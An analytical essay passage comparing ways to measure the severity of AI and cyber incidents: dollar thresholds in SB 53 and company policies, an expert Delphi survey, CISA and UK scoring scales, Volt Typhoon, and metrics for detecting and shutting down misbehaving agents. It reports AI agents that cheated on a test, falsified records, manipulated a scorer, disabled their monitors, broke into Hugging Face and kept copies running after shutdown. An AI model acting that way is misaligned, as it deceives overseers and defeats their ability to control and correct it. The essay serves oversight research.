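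OpenAI's framework sets a much higher damage threshold than any of these laws. It defines severe harm as "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage", or death or grave injury to thousands of people, and NotPetya fell far below both levels.

However, OpenAI's precautions can apply before any damage occurs. The company uses its definition of severe harm to choose which abilities to track, then tests its models for those abilities. In hacking, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The April 2025 version of its rules put the two abilities that made the July attack alarming, acting autonomously for long periods and undermining safeguards, in a separate group for further research, without the same thresholds.

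To be tracked, an ability must also pose a risk of harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. This requirement takes reversibility into account, which the dollar figure does not. It also tends to exclude ordinary cybercrime, where losses build up slowly and victims mostly recover.

Anthropic's thresholds depend even less on money. One threshold in its February 2026 policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets. The concern is that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A system could meet this description without causing any financial loss. The same policy dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, which could make the thresholds less useful by reducing what the company must do when a model crosses one.

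### 272 experts and a $100 billion catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to rank AI risks, shows how much the choice of money threshold matters. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. In this Delphi study, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and could revise their own answers. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

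| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

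The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy. Permanent authoritarian rule counts as catastrophic on this scale even if it causes no economic loss.

Weapons and cyberattacks, which the study treats as one risk, tied for the highest average severity with dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. Loss of control falls partly under dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-copying, which also scored about 21%, and partly under AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, which scored about 17%. With cost-effective precautions, these chances fell to 12%, 12% and 9%, respectively. The margins of error are too wide to say which of the three risks is worst.

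The study's catastrophic level of $100 billion over five years works out to $20 billion a year. One participant objected that damage from attacks involving AI "already far exceeds the $20b per year catastrophic economic impact level". Based on GovAI's estimate for all cybercrime, losses from attacks involving AI would reach $20 billion a year if they made up only 4% of the total. But AI's involvement in an attack doesn't show that it caused the loss, because a criminal who used AI to polish an email might have robbed the same victim without it.

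The participant then compared cyberattacks to earthquakes, which people in some places have learned to expect and rebuild after. This expert expected future attacks to be big but probably recoverable for those who prepare. The participant put cyberattacks in the catastrophic category but described them much as Johansmeyer does, as expensive events that the world can repair.

Saeri and colleagues had seen part of this problem coming. They first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because the yearly damage from some risks was already above that. The change left a gap in the scale, with no level for a loss of $50 billion. It also didn't solve the problem, since all cybercrime together passes $100 billion in about ten weeks. Any steady loss will cross any fixed sum eventually:

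time to cross the threshold = threshold ÷ loss per year

Another participant pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would lose $100 billion if AI put them out of work for a year. That would be terrible for many of them, but it could happen in a future that otherwise goes very well.

Some of the experts behind the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may therefore have been thinking about a large financial loss, and others about a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to picture. They also note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Their figures can't be compared directly with the LEAP panel's much lower ones, because an event must kill a tenth of humanity to count as a catastrophe in LEAP.

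### The price of a life in a threshold

A rule that sets its damage threshold at either a number of deaths or a sum of money seems to treat the two as equally bad. Dividing the sum by the number of deaths gives the price per death that this would imply.

| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Implied price per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |
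| LEAP's smaller disaster | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Delphi study's catastrophe | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

American regulators value a life at about $10 million. California's threshold implies a figure reasonably close to that, especially as its 50 people can include the seriously injured, but the other figures differ from one another by a factor of up to 20,000. Probably nobody intended this, since people choose round numbers that sound serious, and Saeri and colleagues say that their levels may not match across kinds of harm. But the mismatch affects which events qualify. Under the Delphi study's definition, a purely financial loss qualifies far more easily than a deadly event, while under LEAP's the reverse is true.

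### Whether the law should use money at all

The best argument for a dollar threshold is that it is easier to interpret than SB 53's deception clause. Lawyers can honestly read "materially increased catastrophic risk" in opposite ways, and a company protecting its reputation will tend to prefer the reading that lets it stay silent. Courts have long experience adding up repair bills and lost property. A company can also tell in advance roughly which events would cause more than $1 billion in damage, whereas Stix and colleagues found that experts don't agree on what loss of control means.

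A high threshold also makes important reports less likely to be overlooked among minor ones. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents. An emergency office could easily read that many reports, but not a report on every agent that cheats on a test when companies run tens of thousands of agents at once.

A dollar threshold provides less certainty than it appears to, however, because losses take months to add up. Cyence's early estimate for NotPetya would have fallen short of California's threshold, but the figure usually cited now is ten times that threshold. A developer with 15 days to report an attack will often not know whether it cost $500 million or $5 billion. Developers can be most certain about events so large that the authorities would hear about them without a report.

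A threshold based on actual damage also can't serve as a warning, because nobody crosses it until the harm is done. This criticism applies to most of SB 53's reporting rules, but much less to the law's requirements that companies assess risks beforehand, or to company policies based on what a model can do. *Trust but Verify* describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. Near misses are some of the most useful evidence, but developers can lawfully keep many of them private.

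A damage threshold for a single incident doesn't capture losses spread across many small crimes. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that AI would have to increase cybercrime by only 0.2% to add $1 billion a year in losses, the same amount that makes a single incident catastrophic in California. A 20% increase would add $100 billion. If the average victim lost $10,000, that would mean ten million extra crimes a year, none of them near the threshold. Lawmakers could count total losses instead, but then they would face the same problem as the Delphi study, in which ordinary crime qualifies as a catastrophe every few months.

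Ignoring small losses seems the less serious of the two mistakes for a law about catastrophes. Police and banks already deal with fraud and don't need an AI developer to tell them it is happening. But the developer may be the only one who knows that its agents have switched off the systems that monitor them.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the state should amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers. This review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and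 critical safety incident.

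## Measures that could be used beside money

If California's lawmakers wanted to replace the dollar figure in SB 53, they could draw on the severity scales that several organisations already use. These scales rank incidents by several kinds of impact, which may include money. AI companies could also publish non-monetary figures, such as how long they take to notice that an agent is misbehaving.

### The American scoring system

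The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, scores incidents with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. According to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, federal civilian agencies must report an incident within an hour of identifying it, while companies report voluntarily. CISA then considers eight factors, none of which is a sum of money.

The victim supplies four of the eight factors: the effect on its services, the information it lost, how hard recovery will be, and where in the network the intruder was. CISA's analysts judge who the attacker is, how heavily other industries depend on the victim, and how a total loss of the victim's services would affect the country. The remaining factor is how far the intruder has got.

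The location factor has seven levels. The lowest is the outer edge of an office network, level 6 is the equipment that runs machinery, and level 7 is safety systems such as fire suppression. An intruder who has done no damage at level 6 therefore scores higher on this factor than one who is damaging office computers at level 2. The recoverability factor has four levels, from a victim that can predict its recovery time with its existing resources to one that cannot recover.

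*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, a guide to how governments grade attacks, describes the calculation as a weighted average that runs from 0 to 100:

score = sum of (weight × factor score) ÷ sum of the weights

CISA converts the score into a colour. Orange means an incident is likely to have a demonstrable impact on areas such as public health or national security, and black means it poses an imminent threat to lives, national government or wide-scale infrastructure services.

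Outsiders can't check the score. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets anyone try the method, but its settings are notional and differ from the agency's own. Averaging also reduces the effect of an extreme rating on any one factor. If all eight factors had equal weight, moving one from the bottom of its range to the top would add only 12.5 points out of 100. CISA's example of an incident with no possible recovery is the public posting of sensitive data, so such a leak would get the same recoverability rating as a permanent loss of control over AI.

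### Volt Typhoon on the American scale

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, is a good test of this system because its intrusions have caused little direct loss. Bamber and Shelley (2026) write in *Major Cyber Incident* that its break-ins on Guam and the US mainland began in mid-2021. Microsoft and the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand governments exposed the group in May 2023.

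The fullest official account is the advisory on Volt Typhoon that CISA published in 2024, which confirms intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group behind them was preparing to disrupt physical equipment during a crisis or war, because its targets and behaviour didn't fit ordinary spying. China denies any involvement.

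Once inside, the intruders do very little. They log in with genuine passwords, use the network administrators' own tools, and delete selected logs. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours, when a login would look odd. They kept access to some victims for at least five years. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

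| Factor | What investigators found | Level in CISA's guidelines | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on services | No known interruption | Second lowest of eight | Lowers it |
| Information lost | Passwords for whole networks | Second highest of eight | Raises it |
| Recoverability | Victims need outside help and can't tell when they are finished | Second highest of four, or highest | Raises it |
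| Location | Usually the management of the office network, in one case a control system | 3 of 7, or at least 5 | Raises it in the worst case |
| Activity so far | Lasting access but no disruption | Not given | Moderate |
| Attacker | A capable state group | Not given | Raises it |
| Dependence of other industries | Heavy, for power, water and communications | Not given | Raises it |
| Potential impact | Large for a major utility, smaller for a minor supplier | Not given | Varies |

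A rough calculation shows how much these factors matter. It uses only the four that victims report, weights them equally, and spaces the levels evenly from 0 to 100. An office-network intrusion by Volt Typhoon scores 14 for services, 86 for information, 67 for recoverability and 33 for location, an average of 50. The intrusion that reached a control system averages at least 58. In a hypothetical ransomware attack, the attacker shuts down a critical service from the office network and exposes personal data, but the victim can predict how long recovery will take if it gets some extra help. That attack scores 100, 29, 33 and 17 on the same factors, an average of 45. With these invented weights, the office-network intrusion ranks above the ransomware attack, even though the intruder has broken nothing and the ransomware has stopped a critical service.

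Volt Typhoon could score even higher under the guidelines, which give an intruder taking over a local administrator's account as an example of a significant impact on a critical service, even if the service keeps running. On that reading, the control-system case gets 86 for services as well, and its average rises to 76.

The recoverability rating depends on whether the Americans have removed Volt Typhoon from their networks, and officials have disagreed about that. Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency told a conference in 2025 that the hackers had wanted to stay hidden in American networks and "really failed", The Record reported. But a new CISA web page presents the same effort as a success for the Chinese, according to The Washington Times in May 2026. Robert Lee of Dragos said there are compromised sites "we will never find". The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still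 embedded in US utilities* adds that Lee expects some large electricity companies to remove the group, but doesn't expect most water utilities ever to do so.

The latest evidence favours Lee. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* on a three-year operation that also affected Energy Department sites and utilities. If those three years run up to the report, the operation was well under way when Walter spoke. Volt Typhoon hid behind a changing set of hijacked devices and got into hundreds of infrastructure networks, according to Kapko (2026) in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*. Two months earlier, American authorities had disrupted a Chinese-backed campaign against power companies that had also lasted years, according to Jones (2026) in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed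 hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*.

However, a high score reflects what the group could do from where it is, not how likely it is to do it. Most of the harm would come only if China decided to use its access. If fear of retaliation keeps deterring China, the campaign may never cost much more than the search for it. The American system includes potential impact as a factor but has no separate factor for the chance that the attacker will act.

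### Two British scales

The British government's National Risk Register estimates that chance. It plots each risk by likelihood and impact, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) lists seven kinds of impact: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one. Behavioural impact includes public outrage, so an event can score higher partly because it alarms people. Cowen would presumably not accept that alarm as evidence that the event is serious.

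The UK's National Risk Register now covers 95 risks, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). One new entry is a cyberattack on water infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives its likelihood as 5% to 25% and its impact as moderate, with up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. If the upper limits for deaths and cost are meant to be equally bad, each death is valued at no more than about £5 million, somewhat below the roughly £8 million that American regulators use.

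The register is poorly suited to assessing loss of control over AI. Its scenarios are "reasonable" worst cases, which exclude the highly unlikely extremes that people who fear an AI takeover worry about. Its impact scale also stops at 5, the score already given to a national power cut, the loss of drinking water and a pandemic, so human extinction could not score higher than these. The government treats the changing effects of AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method.

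The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit company set up by the insurance industry, grades attacks on Britain after they happen. Its five categories, modelled on those for hurricanes, run from losses under £100 million to losses over £5 billion. The grade also depends on the share of the population affected, but the centre assesses only economic impact and concentrates on immediate losses, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*. It aims to publish within 30 days, so it leaves out slower costs such as lawsuits.

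In a trial run, the centre put the Synnovis attack in category two, with a cost between £100 million and £1 billion. That is at least three times the £32.7 million that Synnovis reported, probably because the centre also counts the cost of delayed operations and catching up on treatment. Yet it put the CrowdStrike crash in category three, above the Synnovis attack, which contributed to a patient's death. If Volt Typhoon had been in Britain, the centre would not have given it a category until it disrupted something.

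Measuring harm in money does have practical advantages, though. In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, Leiserson (2025) praises the centre for explaining how it reached its estimate of £1.9 billion for the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, and how that estimate might change. Leiserson also writes that nobody has used the fund Congress created in 2021 for responding to major cyberattacks, partly because officials find its criteria hard to assess. A published category could settle within weeks whether an attack meets those criteria.

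Other scales measure lost services directly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reserves its top category for attacks that cause severe consequences or loss of life by disrupting essential services for a sustained period or affecting national security. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events*, a 2019 University of Maryland paper, used three dimensions of disruption to grade attacks that overload websites. It found that fewer than 1% of victims suffered the worst outcome, a complete halt to transactions for days or weeks.

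Dale Peterson's *Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation* (2026) multiplies three scores, each from 1 to 10:

impact = severity × reach × duration ÷ 100

The Colonial Pipeline attack scores 3.9 out of 10 and the 2015 power cut in Ukraine 2.9. Peterson designed the formula to stop people from exaggerating small incidents, and multiplication does that very effectively. An intrusion with a severity of 1 can't score more than 1.0, even with the maximum for reach and duration, whereas the average of those three scores would be 7. Volt Typhoon's rank therefore depends heavily on whether the scale adds or multiplies the scores.

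### What an AI company could measure

Scales like these grade an incident after somebody has found it. For loss of control, a more useful measure is how well people can find and stop misbehaving agents, and AI companies have much of the information needed to judge this.

An obvious first measure is the time taken to detect an attack. Hugging Face took about two and a half days in July, OpenAI took at least 12 days, and some victims of Volt Typhoon took at least five years.

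The average time a company takes to detect an intrusion omits intruders nobody has found. Suppose a company detects nine intrusions after a day each, while a tenth stays hidden for five years. Its average is one day until it finds the tenth, then jumps to about 184 days, although its security has just improved. A company that never looked for the tenth would still report an average of one day.

Time to full shutdown is how long people take to stop every copy of a system once they decide to. In July, OpenAI found a version still running six days after it thought the shutdown was complete. Companies could practise shutdowns in drills. But a drill would miss any copies the company doesn't know about, and an agent trying to survive would make sure such copies existed.

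A third figure is the share of agent activity that people or trusted software have checked:

share checked = share recorded × share of records reviewed

If a company records 95% of what its agents do and reviews a fifth of the records, it has checked 19% of their activity. Raising either share helps, but the result is reassuring only if the records are accurate and misbehaviour isn't concentrated in the unchecked part. Some of the July agents falsified records, and the model that investigators relied on most to read the records had taken part in the attack.

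Investigators can also count what agents leave behind, such as copies of themselves or the administrator accounts that OpenAI had to remove in July. Nobody can count the ones that investigators missed, but there is a way to estimate them, which ecologists use to count fish. Two teams search separately, and then:

estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

If one team finds 20 accounts, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 different accounts between them, so about five remain undiscovered. The method assumes that every account is equally easy to find. If an agent hides some accounts well, both teams will miss the same ones and the estimate will be too low.

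All four figures also have a practical weakness, because the company that collects them has reasons to want them to look good. Outside testers could reduce this problem by planting harmless misbehaviour in the company's systems without telling the staff who monitor them. The testers would know how many events there were and when each began. If they planted 50 and the staff found 40, the detection rate would be 80%, and it would reflect the ten misses that the company's own records would leave out.

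### Behaviour and ability in tests

Another measure is how often a model breaks the rules in tests, which can change before any incident takes place. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

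The July attack grew out of attempts to cheat on a test, so these rates are relevant to loss of control. They are also high enough to influence which model a careful company would use. But most cheating is much less serious than breaking into another company, and a low rate can still produce many cases. At 0.8%, about 80 of 10,000 runs would involve cheating. Testing agents in separate runs also doesn't show how they behave once they can talk to one another, which is what made the July attack so bad.

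The other measure is the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. Lyptus Research estimated this at about three hours for the best models of early 2026, and METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have tracked abilities in a similar way. If the length kept doubling every 5.7 months, it would have reached about ten hours by December. At the slower average pace since 2019, it would have reached six hours. These extrapolations could be too high or too low, and measuring how long experts take becomes expensive as tasks get longer.

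### AI in ordinary crime

GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests three signs of AI use in ordinary crime: AI-written code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in fraud operations' hiring. Security companies already collect malicious software, and researchers and police read the forums. But all three signs are ambiguous. AI now writes so much ordinary code that finding it in malicious software may show only that criminals work like other programmers. People on forums boast, and the most capable groups have good reason to stay off them. A fraud operation might dismiss half its callers because AI has replaced them or because the police have raided it. If all three signs changed together, they would be decent evidence that AI was changing crime, but they would not measure victims' losses.

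### Chin's seven dimensions

Some of these measures suit only certain kinds of danger. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts dangers by seven dimensions, which can help in choosing a measure. The next table compares Chin's own classification of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a classification of the Hugging Face break-in that uses the same definitions.

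| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Weapons, according to Chin | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate misuse or accident | Deliberate | Accident, on OpenAI's part |
| Competency | An AI that succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Entity | People, AI or both | People | AI |
| Polarity | One agent or many | One | Many |
| Linearity | A simple chain of causes or one with feedback | Simple chain | Feedback, as agents copied one another |
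| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved or to outsiders | Those involved | Outsiders |
| Order | Direct or knock-on effects | Direct | Mostly direct |

The two differ on five of the seven dimensions, so a precaution that works for one may do little for the other. To prevent deliberate misuse, Chin recommends checking customers' identities, but this would not have helped OpenAI, whose own staff were running the agents. For accidents, Chin recommends analysing the cause of each incident, and for groups of agents, mapping how the agents interact.

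The seven dimensions classify risks but do not score them. They omit severity and reversibility, which appear in earlier schemes that Chin cites. How a risk is classified can also be disputed. For example, Chin describes the harm from weapons as falling mainly on those involved, although most victims of an engineered disease would be bystanders.

### Five cases, five rankings

The table below applies five measures to cases from earlier sections. People-days without service is the number of people who lose a service multiplied by the number of days they go without it.

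| Case | Money | Deaths | People-days without service | Time to detection | Control regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | About $10 billion, half of it traced to victims | None known | Unknown | Hours at most, once it began destroying data | Yes, though some data was lost |
| Synnovis | About $40 million for the company; $125 million to $1.25 billion for the economy | One confirmed | Unknown; 11,862 postponed appointments and procedures | Immediate once files were locked; earlier access unknown | Yes for the systems, no for the stolen data |
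| Volt Typhoon | Unknown | None known | None known | At least five years for some victims | Not fully |
| Hugging Face break-in | Unknown; $100 million is a high guess | None | None reported | About 2.5 days for Hugging Face; 12 days to ten weeks for OpenAI | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Modelled blackout | $100 billion | Not estimated; 10,000 if one person in 10,000 died | 700 million | Immediate for the blackout; unknown for the preparations | Yes, after a week, by assumption |

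The blackout ranks first by money, and NotPetya second. Synnovis is probably third, because even the low end of the range for its cost to the economy is above the high guess for Hugging Face. Volt Typhoon can't be ranked, but its direct losses look small. By deaths, the blackout still ranks first if close to one person in 10,000 died, but Synnovis moves ahead of NotPetya, even though NotPetya cost at least eight times as much. The blackout also leads on people-days, by so much that filling in the unknowns for Synnovis would not put it ahead.

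The last two columns nearly reverse the order. Volt Typhoon took longest to detect, followed by the Hugging Face break-in if OpenAI's delay counts. NotPetya drops to the bottom because it was impossible to miss. Regaining control also takes longest with Volt Typhoon, since utilities may never find some of the intruders.

Measuring outages in people-days treats a million people without power for a week the same as seven million without it for a day, though the longer outage is likely to be much more dangerous for anyone who depends on a pump or a refrigerated medicine. It would be better to count only the people who can't safely do without the service they lose, but utilities would have to know who they are.

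The measures officials choose can determine which attacks are reported to them. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, gave Computer Weekly the example of a 2021 attack that halted cancer operations across Ireland. The health service did not have to notify regulators until the criminals published some patients' data.

### Choosing between cases without a common unit

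A government with $1 billion to spend can't tell from the table whether to harden the grid or hunt for Volt Typhoon. A defender of the money measure can fairly object that five rankings are less useful than one.

Comparing cyberattacks doesn't always require a common unit. The modelled blackout is worse than NotPetya in money and almost certainly in lost services and lives, so a government can rank those two without deciding what a death is worth. When the measures disagree, as they do for the blackout and Volt Typhoon, it has to decide how much each one counts. Combining the measures into a single score requires the same decision. If the American system gives location twice the weight of recoverability, 20 extra points for location count as much as 40 for recoverability. Those weights set an exchange rate, as a value of $10 million per life does, but CISA doesn't publish them.

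Regulators could instead set limits and use money only to find the cheapest way of meeting them. For example, a rule might require companies to be able to shut down every known copy of a model within an hour, at a cost to the industry of $500 million a year. Regulators could write this rule without putting a price on extinction. But by keeping it, they imply that faster shutdown is worth at least $500 million a year, and people who think the money would save more lives in hospitals can then argue for spending it there.

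Another objection is that people will manipulate any indicator that matters. A company can shorten its reported time to detection by dating the start of an incident from the first alert, or train a model on the kinds of scenario that a public tracker uses. People distort loss figures too, because victims hide attacks and security vendors exaggerate them. The AI agents may also try to influence an indicator, as they did with the scorer in July. Testers can change their scenarios and keep some secret, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends.

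The objection to task length is that it measures ability rather than harm. A model that can do ten hours of a hacker's work harms nobody if no one uses it for hacking, or if defenders use it to repair their software first. GovAI's study of the grid also found that a very large attack would depend on organising many operations at once, which no single task measures. A very capable model can also behave well. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is among the most capable models on sale, had the lowest cheating rate that Gray Swan published.

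SaferAI's model of cyber risk sensibly treats AI ability as one input to an estimate of damage. If defenders improve as fast as attackers, the length of the tasks AI can complete could double while losses from cybercrime stay the same. That would be good news about crime, but OpenAI could not infer from it whether the next group of agents could get out of a test environment.
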